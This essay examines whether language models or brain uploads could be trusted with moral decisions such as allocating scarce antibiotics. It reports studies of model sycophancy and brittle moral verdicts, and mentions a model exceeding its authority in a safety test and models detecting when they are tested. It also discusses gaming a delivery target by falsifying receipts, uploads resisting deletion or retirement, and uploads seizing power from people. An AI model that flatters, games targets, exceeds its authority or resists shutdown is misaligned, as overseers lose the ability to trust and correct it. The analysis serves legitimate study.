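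Artem Karpov and colleagues tried the same approach with moral judgement instead of speech comprehension in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024). They trained several fairly small language models on a collection of moral judgements, on brain scans of people judging stories about wrongdoing, or on both. Larger models generally judged better and matched the scans better, but the training did not significantly improve the match, even for models trained on the scans themselves.

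One null result with small models doesn't rule out the approach. There are far fewer scans of people making moral judgements than of people listening to stories, and a scan also reflects many things besides the judgement, such as sentence length. The researchers who made the scans Karpov's team used had found that activity in one region, near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, differed between deliberate and accidental harm. A model that learned this difference might become better at telling a nurse's mistake from a deputy's theft.

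That would improve the model's moral competence, but it still wouldn't make the model care. Brain-tuning trains a model to predict a volunteer's brain activity when she reads about a wronged patient. Her sympathy is one cause of that activity, but a model can learn to predict the effects of sympathy without having any. Learning to predict them also doesn't give the model a new goal, so it would keep pursuing whatever goals it had before.

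Using the director's own brain would not help much either. If engineers had scanned her for some hours while she judged difficult cases, and tuned a language model on the results, the model would predict the blood flow in her brain a little better than before. They would have learned more about what she would do about the antibiotics by spending those hours asking her.

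## What language models learn of human morality without a brain

The language model that the minister turned down was built without using a brain or a recording of one. It can still explain why the sickest patients should usually get scarce antibiotics first, and it will usually recommend giving them out that way.

### From human text to moral verdicts

A language model begins as a large set of random numbers. At each point in an enormous amount of text, it gives every possible next word a probability, and the training program adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word the writer used. Human writing is full of moral judgement, in advice columns, court rulings, novels and family quarrels. After "He read his daughter's diary without asking, which was", many writers would put something like "wrong". To predict such words well, a model has to learn what people condemn, and because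 people argue, it learns many of their reasons too. It also learns their prejudices and excuses, and at this stage it will continue a letter by a bigot as readily as one by a judge.

In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second program learns to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is roughly 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Some developers also write principles and have a model grade answers against them, which takes less human labour.

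In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) say that training on human feedback has brought models' moral preferences closer to people's. They also describe a side effect called sycophancy. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree even when the person is wrong.

Both kinds of training reward an answer regardless of what produced it. When a rater approves of sending the antibiotics north, the model may have weighed how ill the patients were, matched the question to textbook cases in which the poor district is the right answer, or predicted what the rater wanted to read. Each earns the same reward, so training strengthens whichever process produced the answer. The student who asked her teacher about plagiarism was in a similar position, except that the model has learned from millions of people who disagreed with one another.

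### A call for tests of competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models have moral competence, rather than only whether they perform well. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, explains why they thought it necessary. Many people prefer an AI's moral reasoning to a human's, even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, and some researchers had concluded that models have moral expertise. Haas and colleagues reply that plausible advice doesn't establish expertise. They also think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. The site's example of a decision that requires such proof is how to allocate organs for transplant, which is close to what the minister has in mind.

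One obstacle is that models have read most of the moral test questions in existence, along with the commentary on them. The roadmap therefore proposes new cases that a system relying on resemblance would get wrong. In one, a father donates sperm to help his son have a child, who will genetically be the son's half-sibling. According to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a model that rejects the plan simply as incest is probably matching patterns, because the plan only superficially resembles incest. This test will soon stop being useful, since later models will have read about it.

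Models are also brittle, meaning a small change in the form of a question can change the answer. Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they could reply freely or had to pick from a list. Haas and colleagues want examiners to repeat each case in many wordings and formats.

Another difficulty is that the same detail can matter in one context and not in another. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Examiners should add and remove such details to check whether the answers change only when they should, as in the minister's test for the distance rule.

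Finally, morality varies between professions and cultures. The roadmap suggests asking a model to reason by biomedical ethics in one case and by military rules of engagement in another, but it doesn't claim that a test can solve the problem. A model that does this well has learned at least two codes, but a good lawyer can also learn both without believing in either. May thinks that no current system has moral competence, though future ones might.

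### Reversing a choice by relabelling it

Oh and Demberg's April 2025 paper is very probably the source of the often-repeated finding that language models reverse their moral choices when the labels on the options change. They re-examined a study in which Takemoto had given language models a well-known survey about self-driving cars. In each scenario, a car's brakes fail and the model must choose who dies by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". In Takemoto's study, the models had seemed to share some human preferences, such as sparing people rather than pets.

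Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. They also tried other trivial changes, such as swapping the order or turning the final instruction into a question, for 16 versions in all.

| Model | Choices that changed with the new labels | Same choice in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 38% | 0.01% |
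| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 20% | 12.6% |

Llama 2 mostly chose "Case 1" under the old labels and almost always "(B)" under the new ones, when it gave a usable answer at all. This looked like a change of values because the original study hadn't balanced the order of its options. When the scenarios compared people of high and low social status, choosing Case 1 favoured the high-status group about three times in four. Llama 2's tendency to choose the first option therefore looked like a preference for high-status people, which seemed to reverse when the labels changed.

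The models did much better when one option killed people and the other spared them. Evidently they could follow the instructions but had trouble when values conflicted. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about the moral preferences of language models don't hold up. That conclusion is fair for the models in the table, but these are old and mostly small. The team also gave the balanced scenarios to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had steadier preferences, but didn't run the relabelling test on them.

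### Whether newer models still do it

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The trials used twenty dilemmas and varied how much the models reasoned before answering, for 23 combinations of model and setting. A model might answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" because it favors the word, the word's position on the page, or the verdict it expresses. To separate these effects, Huang asked both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", printed "yes" first or second, and replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

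On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the usual check, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards giving an affirmative verdict, whatever the labels. All 23 combinations showed at least one measurable bias like these, although those in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning were all small. So newer models still change their answers with the form of the question, and neither size nor release date predicts by how much.

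The form of the question matters most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the chance of choosing an option as 1/(1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)). Here θ is how strongly the model favours the option, from −1 to 1, m is how much the form of the question shifts that preference, and s is how gradually a preference turns into a choice. If m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model with θ = 0.05 chooses the option 85 per cent of the time with one form of the question and 22 per cent with the other. A model with θ = 0.9 chooses it nearly 100 per cent of the time with one form and 95 per cent with the other.

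A program can do harm even if it is arbitrary only when the arguments are nearly equal. If the minister's program received the districts in alphabetical order and favoured the last on the list, the same districts would win every close call, and over a year this would amount to a serious injustice. She could prevent it by shuffling the list, if she knew about the problem.

Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5 per cent made a clear choice, and the two families of classifying models never disagreed about which course a reply had chosen. These decisions agreed well with ratings Huang had collected separately (median correlation 0.87). Much of the instability therefore comes from forcing a judgement into a one-word answer. Huang warns that a coherent set of judgements doesn't establish moral competence.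 *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that human moral judgements also shift with order and wording, and that nobody has settled whether models shift more.

### Advice that depends on the conversation

A minister's officials would talk to the program at length, which brings other problems. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Haas and several others who wrote the roadmap also worked on the study. In each conversation, a user described a dilemma with no obvious answer, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the advice, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters in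 86 per cent of a sample.

| What changed | Should it matter? | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The user talked about the weather | No | None |
| The user mentioned a new, relevant fact | Yes | Moved by up to 0.66 on average |
| The two reasons came in the opposite order | No | Reversed in 13 to 22% of cases |
| The reasons came in two messages instead of one | No | Reversed in 10 to 24% of cases |
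| The user first gave an opinion | No | Moved 0.04 to 0.13 towards the user in three models, with no significant effect on Claude |

The order mattered only when the reasons came in separate messages, and then the later reason counted for more. This can be explained charitably, since someone who hears advice and replies "but I did promise my sister" may be showing how much the promise matters to her. When users gave their opinions first, the models' reasons shifted along with their advice, and their replies more often contained language that justified what the user already wanted to do. This is harder to excuse, because an adviser who would have found equally good reasons for the opposite course isn't being guided by reasons.

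*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that seven models judged a situation more acceptable when it was associated with a positive emotion and less acceptable when it was associated with a negative one. On one set of questions this reversed up to 20 per cent of judgements, though more capable models were less affected. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found four models fairly resistant to superficial changes in a story but very sensitive to whose point of view it was told from.

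Developers can train away some of this inconsistency without improving the model's judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for moral arguments that it graded itself. Afterwards, swapping the order of the options reversed 6.6 per cent of its verdicts on ambiguous cases, down from 14.3 per cent. But when given each side's account of the same quarrel in turn, it still favoured whoever was giving the account 44 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent before. It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's slanted description of the facts.

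### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

Suppose the minister's program receives forty pages of reports each morning. On page 31, one district's infection count drops to zero. A paragraph about staffing on page 12 mentions that the district's only laboratory has closed. Someone with the director's experience would see that people there may be dying uncounted. A test question that began "A district can no longer diagnose its patients" would leave out the hardest part, which is working that out from the two pages.

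*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, calls the ability to pick out such facts moral sensitivity and finds that researchers hardly ever test it under realistic conditions. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one required verdicts, and 48 per cent also required justifications. A third looked at how models handle the relevant features of a case, but almost all used cases already trimmed to the relevant facts. Only one gave models a raw stream of information. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging, an ability the case of the closed laboratory requires.

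*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the trimming helps. In the first experiment, six models and some lay people answered questions about 12 published moral stories. They had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Then 590 members of the public compared the answers two at a time. The second experiment added professional philosophers and used 586 new judges and 12 stories from an unpublished collection. In these stories, the relevant facts were scattered among irrelevant ones and the morally loaded words had been removed.

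The researchers gave each source of answers a strength β, with lay people at zero. The chance that a source's answer beats a lay person's is then 1/(1 + e^−β). The table converts their results for spotting relevant features into expected wins out of 100.

| Source of the answer | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56 | No significant difference |
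| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five questions. In the second, which used new stories, three of the six models did worse at spotting relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing them. But the models gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did, so their weakness seems to be in spotting and weighing relevant features.

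The gaps are modest, and the comparison favoured the humans. For each story the researchers picked the best of several human answers but took each model's first, so the "lay person" in the table is unusually thoughtful. Oddly, philosophers did no better than anyone else. Perhaps their training doesn't help with everyday problems, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise a better answer. With only 12 stories in each experiment, the gaps may also partly reflect the particular stories used. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may notice more. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust scores from tidy cases, which include most published scores.

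### Verdicts and conduct

A model that condemns an act when asked about it may still perform that act to finish a task. Snoswell and colleagues think that models' grasp of moral concepts far exceeds their moral behaviour. They see an opportunity in this, because judging an answer is often easier than producing a good one, and developers could use a model's better judgements to train its conduct. The experiment with self-graded arguments suggests some caution. If the judgements favour whoever tells the story, training on them is likely to teach the model the same bias.

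Suppose a system working on a task in a safety test goes beyond what its operators allowed. If asked whether it is acceptable to exceed one's authority, the same system would very likely have said no. Such cases show that asking a system about ethics can't replace testing how it behaves.

Misconduct alone doesn't show that a system has bad values. During a long technical job, it may have failed to notice that a rule applied, as it might miss the closed laboratory. Its training may have rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than staying within limits. Or its answers about ethics and its actions may come from different parts of its training, with nothing to make them agree. Calling a person weak or hypocritical for knowingly breaking her own rules assumes that she has one settled set of commitments, and Snoswell and colleagues doubt that a language model is an integrated individual in this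 way. To infer from misconduct alone that a model knows right from wrong and doesn't care would repeat the leap that Cima and colleagues made about psychopathic offenders. Engineers can look inside a model for further evidence, but only to a limited extent.

Such cases also don't show how often a system misbehaves in ordinary use, because safety testers deliberately look for failures. A clean record in tests would be weaker evidence than it seems if the system could tell it was being tested.

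The minister could run her own test of the program's conduct. She might give it control of a mock ordering system and a delivery target that it could meet by marking lost shipments as received.

### Whether these systems have any moral competence

The definition of moral competence doesn't require neurons, and models pass some of the usual tests for it. Models changed their advice when Tennant and colleagues added a relevant fact, but not when they added small talk about the weather. When Huang let models answer freely, their decisions agreed with ratings gathered under two dozen other conditions. Wording influences models most when the arguments are nearly balanced, which is also when people waver. Even some older models gave answers that compared well with carefully chosen human ones, on stories the models can't have read before. A rule of thumb like "send it to the district farthest from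 the capital" could not produce all these results. We would call a person with this record easily led, but we wouldn't say she had no idea what matters morally.

The sceptic can reply that the weather is too obviously irrelevant to fool anyone. The advice did change when the irrelevant factor was more tempting, such as the user's opinion or the latest argument. In that experiment, Tennant and colleagues had another model write the relevant facts to push against the advice already given, so a model that gave way to any objection would have looked responsive to reasons. Steady judgements prove little either, since the rule about distance from the capital is also steady. On this view, a model produces whatever reply suits the conversation. Moral considerations usually shape that reply because they shape what people write, but they stop doing so as soon as something else has more influence on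 it.

The sceptic's explanation doesn't fit every result. Users' opinions did not significantly sway Claude Opus 4.6, but new facts moved its advice by up to 0.4 in everyday dilemmas, which is hard to explain as mere compliance. In dilemmas about AI systems, however, it barely responded to new reasons for acting. May's flat denial therefore seems too strong. Some current models probably respond to moral considerations when someone states them plainly and they clearly favour one option.

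The minister's job would rarely be like that. Hospitals would press their own cases, reports would leave things out, and many of the choices would be close. The evidence that models are competent in those conditions is weak. The evidence that they have understanding in Hills's sense is weaker still, because that requires sound judgement in cases that nobody has prepared. On concern, none of these experiments made a model give up anything for the person it was advising.

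## Whether a faithfully copied person would stay trustworthy

If the scan were perfect, the copy would at first have the director's memories, temper and scruples, and it would turn down a bribe just as she would. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) assume that an upload starts out as an exact replica and that its own experiences then change it. Those experiences would be very different from the director's. She earned her reputation while living at the same speed as everyone around her, in one body, in a job that others could take away.

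### Running fast

If the copy ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience a one-minute wait for an official's answer as nearly 17 hours. A weekend with the ministry closed would last five and a half years for the copy. Between annual reviews it would live through a thousand years, fifty times the length of the record the minister relied on in trusting it. People's values shift over a few decades even when no one tampers with them, and the copy would have far longer to change, mostly without human company.

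The nearest human cases are solitary confinement and long postings to remote places. Prisoners held alone often become anxious, depressed or paranoid, and people who winter at polar stations tend to get irritable and withdrawn. But prisoners don't choose their isolation, and many were unwell before it began, while polar crews are carefully selected and know when they are going home. Studies of both groups also deal mainly with mood and clear thinking rather than honesty or concern for others. Nobody has been isolated for centuries, so the minister has reason to worry but can't predict from these cases what would happen.

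The operators could pause the copy between conversations, but then it would lose much of the advantage of being fast. They could also run several uploads together for company. That would probably be kinder, but the group's values might drift away from everyone else's, with no outsider quick enough to notice.

### Being copied, reset and edited

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to stop a copy's motives from drifting. The operators save the copy in a state they have tested thoroughly, let it work for a short time, delete it and start again from the saved state. They can run as many copies as they like, and each one begins with the same motives.

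The drawback of resetting a copy every Monday is that it can't learn from anything that happened the week before. It could read notes about a mistake it made with the northern district, but it would never have lived with the consequences. Robin Hanson replies to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies doing different jobs adapt to them, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An employer who keeps resetting everyone to a single version gives up most of that learning. If the employer lets the copies adapt instead, it must expect their values to diverge, which Hanson thinks could be expensive to detect and correct.

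Frequent deletion might also change how a copy thinks about death. Shulman suggests that many people could accept it calmly. He cites a 2009 survey in which over a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. He imagines a war in which retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but for copies committed to a common cause it would be no worse than the deletions of a normal working day. A copy that thought this way about itself might still value the lives of patients who have no backups, much as a soldier can be ready to die and still protect civilians. There is no human evidence on this, because nobody has ever had a backup. Identical twins start out very alike and can grow apart, but unlike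 copies they never share a lifetime of memories.

Editing is a more direct threat. Shulman expects programmers to experiment with changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Suppose an edit makes the director's copy slightly less upset by complaints, so that it gets through more cases in a day. When the programmers ask whether it would mind a second edit of the same kind, it is already less easily upset. The copy could approve every step and end up with a character that the director would have found repellent. A single dose of an antidepressant shifted the moral judgements of Crockett's volunteers, but they were back to normal within days and could look back on the experience. The operators could similarly wake an unedited copy and ask what it thinks of the changes, which is impossible for a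 person whose character has changed over twenty years.

The copy would also depend completely on whoever runs the computer. Unlike a director, who can resign if she disagrees with her board, the copy needs its operators' permission to go on existing, and they may be able to read its thoughts. People who are much less dependent, such as junior staff and long-term patients, often tell those in charge what they want to hear. The copy might do the same, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Because others control the copy, trusting it also means trusting everyone who will ever have access to it, including a future minister who wants the medicines sent to districts that voted for her.

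### Life without an ordinary body

The copy would no longer get tired, go hungry, catch infections or grow old, so it might lose touch with people who do. It would remember these experiences, but they would be further and further in the past.

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can move little except their eyes. In surveys, most of those who reply call themselves happy, although the unhappiest may be less likely to reply. This suggests that someone can lose nearly all movement without their personality collapsing. But these people still have living bodies that get tired and ill, and families and nurses who look after them. We can also infer little from their happiness about how they would treat others if they had great power.

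Losing the body would not necessarily make a copied person less greedy. The essay *3. Uploading*, part of an online series on AI and ethics, rejects the idea that digital dictators would settle for virtual palaces. People also want security, admiration, advantages for their relatives and the ability to make others do things their way. The director's copy could have no use for money and still want the best hospital in the country for her husband.

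### Holding power

The proverb that power corrupts covers two mechanisms. Power may change what a person wants, for instance because subordinates flatter her until she overrates her own judgement. It also changes what she can get away with, which can alter her behaviour even if her values stay the same.

A crude model makes the second mechanism clear. Suppose someone abuses her position whenever

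g > w × h + p × c

where g is what she would gain, h is the harm to others, w is how much she minds that harm, p is the chance of getting caught, and c is what getting caught would cost her. Take arbitrary values of g = 10, w = 0.1, h = 50, p = 0.5 and c = 20. The right-hand side is 5 + 10 = 15, so she stays honest. Now give her so much power that nobody can catch her. With p = 0, the right-hand side falls to 5, and she abuses her position without having become any more selfish. A perfect copy preserves w, but the minister is about to change g, p and c. The director's habit of admitting mistakes that she could have hidden suggests that her honesty didn't depend much on p. But a hospital offers modest temptations, and her record can't show what she would do for a much larger gain.

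The essay on uploading cites historical evidence that only a tiny proportion of autocrats have served their citizens' interests, and gives Stalin as an example of one who did not. It acknowledges that this sample may be biased. People who become autocrats usually wanted power badly and defeated rivals to get it, so their conduct doesn't show what power would do to someone who was offered it on her deathbed. Psychologists can avoid this bias by putting randomly chosen volunteers in charge of others, but the volunteers' authority usually lasts less than an hour and little depends on it.

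According to the essay, dictators hardly ever retire, because once they have made enough enemies, stepping down is no longer safe. This applies even to people with no taste for power. An upload that had refused medicines to powerful hospitals for years would have enemies too, and if its operators planned to delete it when it left office, it would have an even stronger motive to stay. The essay half-seriously proposes a comfortable protection programme for dictators who are willing to retire. Guaranteeing that an upload would continue to exist after leaving office would be both kind and a sensible precaution.

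### Human values and other people's interests

*3. Uploading* calls it a dangerous mistake to assume that uploads would be aligned with human values because they have human values. People who hope uploading would solve the alignment problem sometimes reason this way. But having human values is not enough to make people safe for one another, because people with the same kind of values can want incompatible things. Two mothers may love their children equally and in the same way, and for that very reason each would want the last course of antibiotics for her own child.

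The essay describes an aligned agent as one that would have no self-interested desires, would want to survive only to keep helping, and would aim solely at what is best for the people it served. Even very good parents aren't that selfless. By this standard, no upload of a human would be aligned, including an upload of the director.

The standard is higher than the minister needs. She doesn't mind if the copy also wants to be admired, as long as the patients get their medicines. Most judges and doctors have families and mortgages, and they still do a reasonably honest job. The essay argues that the law keeps people with ordinary abilities under control, and that this wouldn't work on uploads with even mildly superhuman ones. But it also acknowledges that the police fail to solve most crimes less serious than murder, so fear of punishment can't be the whole reason people behave tolerably. Conscience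 and habit, which a faithful copy would keep, must also be a large part of the reason. Conscience alone has a poor record in people with absolute power, though, so it matters a great deal whether human institutions would still restrain a copy.

### Whether institutions would bind copies

Officials who might abuse their power face audits, rivals, fixed terms, the threat of prison and eventually death. Each of these would work less well on uploads. While an auditor spent a month on the accounts, a copy running a thousand times faster would have the equivalent of 83 years to prepare its answers. A court that convicted one copy of theft would have to decide whether to punish the others, which had the same character but hadn't stolen anything. An uploaded ruler also wouldn't die of old age, so a bad one could stay in power indefinitely.

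The essay proposes two remedies. The first, which is reasonable, is for all copies of one person to share a single vote and a single set of rights, so that nobody could win an election by duplicating herself. The second is for a well-aligned AI, at least twice as clever as the cleverest upload, to enforce the law. This requires someone to have solved the alignment problem already, so the essay concludes that people need aligned AI before they can safely have uploads.

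Hanson is less worried about institutions because he thinks property rights, contracts and trade would be mostly enough, as they were for farmers who had to live off their own land or starve. Copies could even agree to the terms of their lives before they were created, including what they would own and when their lives would end. This is plausible for a society of many competing uploads under a working legal system, but less reassuring when the uploads run that system.

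An official who wants to abuse her power normally needs help from others, such as a clerk to falsify figures or a driver to take a lorry to the wrong address, and either may refuse or tell a journalist. Shulman notes that a government could instead staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one saved mind. It could run one copy for every resident and replace each with a fresh one before its views changed. He says such a state could protect a liberal constitution or set up a permanent tyranny. The outcome would depend on whose mind was copied, since no clerk would refuse an order that the head of government was willing to give.

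### Nine people and nine copies

The minister might try to limit the risk by appointing a committee of nine, with five votes needed to decide. Suppose the nine are unrelated and each has a 10 per cent chance of being someone who would abuse this power. The chance that exactly k of them are corrupt is C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. Adding the results for k from five to nine gives about a 0.09 per cent chance of a corrupt majority.

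If the minister fills the nine seats with copies of the director, the risk is 10 per cent. She isn't sure whether this power would corrupt the director, and nine copies don't give her nine separate chances of being right, because either all of them would resist the temptation or none would.

But copies are not always the worse choice. If each member could empty a warehouse alone, the danger would be that at least one of them was corrupt.

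| | Nine independent people | Nine identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| A majority is corrupt | 0.09% | 10% |
| At least one is corrupt | 61% | 10% |

Identical copies are therefore safer in jobs where one bad person can do great harm, but much more dangerous in jobs where people are supposed to check each other. The minister wants the protection that comes from people checking each other.

The two columns are extremes. Real people aren't fully independent, since the same threat or fashionable bad idea can sway a whole committee, and copies would diverge somewhat as they dealt with different districts. Suppose all nine members act alike with probability s and otherwise act independently. The risk of a corrupt majority is then s × 10 + (1 − s) × 0.09 per cent. When s is only 0.1, the risk is about 1.1 per cent, twelve times the figure for independent people. When s is 0.5, it is about 5 per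 cent. Modest differences between the copies would therefore do little to make the committee safe, and choosing nine different people, uploaded or not, would help more.

### Whom to upload first

Feygin and colleagues think choosing the first upload is a little like choosing a god, and they look for guidance in how people have filled other unusual positions. They borrow the idea of a long training period from NASA's selection of astronauts, and candidates could also use that time to change their minds. They follow the Human Genome Project in banning donations from members of the research team, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They would also exclude the team's close relatives.

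Candidates would have to be volunteers aged 21 to 65, with no serious brain injury, no conviction for a violent crime and no diagnosis from a list of psychiatric conditions. They should be friendly, charitable and averse to conflict, care about everyone's welfare and have little interest in power. The organisers would first advertise as widely as possible and ask for a short essay. The remaining candidates would then take a deliberately long and tedious set of tests. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see what they were really like.

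This procedure is more careful than the ones most countries use to choose a head of government, but it has some weaknesses. Candidates know that the people they live with are judging them, and the winner gains a kind of immortality, so a patient manipulator would have good reason to be charming for a year. Some of the excluded diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder, are very weak evidence about whether a person is honest. An aversion to conflict would be a drawback in this job because the copy must often refuse influential hospitals, and a pleasant person who hated arguments might give in and let the patients in the north go without.

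Feygin and colleagues also suggest that the first upload should be an expert on AI safety or, better, that several safety researchers, ideally from different cultures, should be uploaded together in case one of them turns out badly. Uploading several people at once is their best suggestion, for the reason the committee of nine illustrates. It works only if the members are free to disagree and nobody can later outvote the rest by making copies of one member.

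Uploading a person could also expose her secrets and those of the people she has known. Feygin and colleagues would therefore ask for consent from the donor's close relations as well as the donor. If the donor were a hospital director, her copy would also know everything that patients and staff had told her in confidence, and anyone able to search its memory might learn it too.

### Whether volunteers would be unusual

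The first volunteers are unlikely to be typical. Early scans would destroy the brain and might well fail, so they would attract people who are dying or who enjoy risk. Some AI safety researchers fear that the scans would also attract people who want power.

In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested part of this question with 1,007 English-speaking adults recruited online. The participants answered personality questionnaires, judged 12 moral dilemmas, and then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one. His body falls to the ground and he wakes up inside a computer. The participants rated whether he had acted rightly.

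The researchers had predicted that people with more psychopathic traits would approve more. That link was weak and disappeared when they made small changes to their statistical model. In an exploratory analysis, they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people for calculated self-interest, and found a more robust link, with a simple correlation of 0.18. Willingness to sacrifice one person for several predicted approval better (0.26), and sensitivity to sexual disgust predicted lower approval more strongly still (−0.32).

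A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation between people, but small correlations matter more at the extremes. Suppose that enthusiasm and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve, and that only the most enthusiastic 1 per cent of people volunteer. The volunteers would be about half a standard deviation more Machiavellian than average. Between 5 and 6 per cent of them would be among the most Machiavellian 2 per cent of the population, nearly three times the proportion in the general population.

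That calculation assumes that people who approve of the scientist also want to take his place, which the study didn't test. Someone could think he did nothing wrong and have no wish to imitate him. People may also have innocent reasons for wanting to be uploaded. A dying woman, for example, might agree to a scan because she fears death. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, report earlier findings that people who fear death approve of uploading more, and that religious people may approve of it less. Still, the findings suggest that whoever chooses the first upload should approach people with good records who haven't applied, as well as screen those who have.

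### Which copies would multiply

Choosing the first upload well would matter less if other people then chose which uploads to copy. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy run by emulations, Hanson argues that competition would lead employers to copy the most productive minds until most emulations descended from perhaps a few hundred people. Those people would tend to be clever and extremely hardworking.

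According to Shulman, if an emulation can earn more than it costs to rent the hardware it runs on, someone can profit by making another copy. Copying continues until wages fall to that cost. At that point, an emulation with even a slight advantage can outbid the others for computing time, and those that can't pay stop running.

Suppose two uploads allocate medicines for competing contractors. One is the director's copy, which spends 5 per cent of its time rechecking reports that look odd. The other skips these checks, so its numbers grow 5 per cent faster in each round of copying. If they start with equal numbers, after 100 rounds there are about 131 copies of the careless one for each copy of the director. Over 99 per cent of the workforce now neglects odd reports, although no individual's values have changed. So the minister could have uploaded the most trustworthy person in the country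 and still ended up with a workforce she would not have chosen.

Competition doesn't always reward carelessness. Customers may pay extra for copies that check their reports, if they can tell which ones do, and Shulman thinks that thorough testing and direct observation of the software could give a clear picture of a copy's loyalties. The danger is greatest where customers notice speed and price but can't see quality. The allocation of medicines fits that description quite well, because deaths that go uncounted don't lead to complaints. Hanson expects some selection for uploads that peacefully accept the terms of their existence, including its end. Those uploads would be convenient workers, but an upload can be willing to be switched off without caring about the sick.

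Instead of running a market, the minister could license one upload, fix the number of copies and forbid unapproved changes. But Shulman worries that countries, like firms, compete. If the economy could double in weeks, a country with stricter rules might soon become much weaker than its neighbours, and would be tempted to drop those rules.

Ordinary people would also have to live alongside the uploads that won the competition. Hanson expects some of these people to get by on income from investments in the new economy. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, since far cleverer uploads should be able to find a way to take that income as well. Whether they would depends on which values had survived the competition and who was enforcing property rights by then.

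### Safeguards that may wrong the copy

Operators could respond to these dangers by confining the copy, watching it, resetting it, and testing it in staged situations. Such precautions are acceptable for equipment, but Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that the same measures would seriously wrong a being with moral status, one that people owe consideration for its own sake.

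They make the case with a story set in the 2080s about an emulation called Emma, built by an imaginary company. Her makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any one person. They then adjust her by trial and error through the equivalent of millions of years of confused half-consciousness. Once she can think clearly, they repeatedly make her believe she has escaped, and watch what she does. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, alter her and try again. They attach fear and anxiety to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them, and give her an aversion to thinking about her own values. Finally, they sell copies of her, including special editions for armies and dictatorships.

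Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment. Six of them come directly from safeguards that the minister might want.

| Safeguard | Danger it guards against | The wrong, if the copy has moral status |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting and resetting | Values that change over time | Destroying a person |
| Editing motives | Selfish or hostile aims | Brainwashing |
| Staged tests | Good behaviour put on for the examiners | Deception on a huge scale |
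| Confinement | Escape or unauthorised copying | Imprisoning someone innocent |
| Reading its thoughts | Secret plans | Total surveillance |
| Capping its abilities | Too much power | Stunting its development |

The other four are creating Emma to serve other people's purposes, making her suffer, making her work without fair pay or free consent, and giving her no political voice. Bradley and Saad add that a mind so unusual might be vulnerable to harms that humans can't imagine, so avoiding all ten might not be enough.

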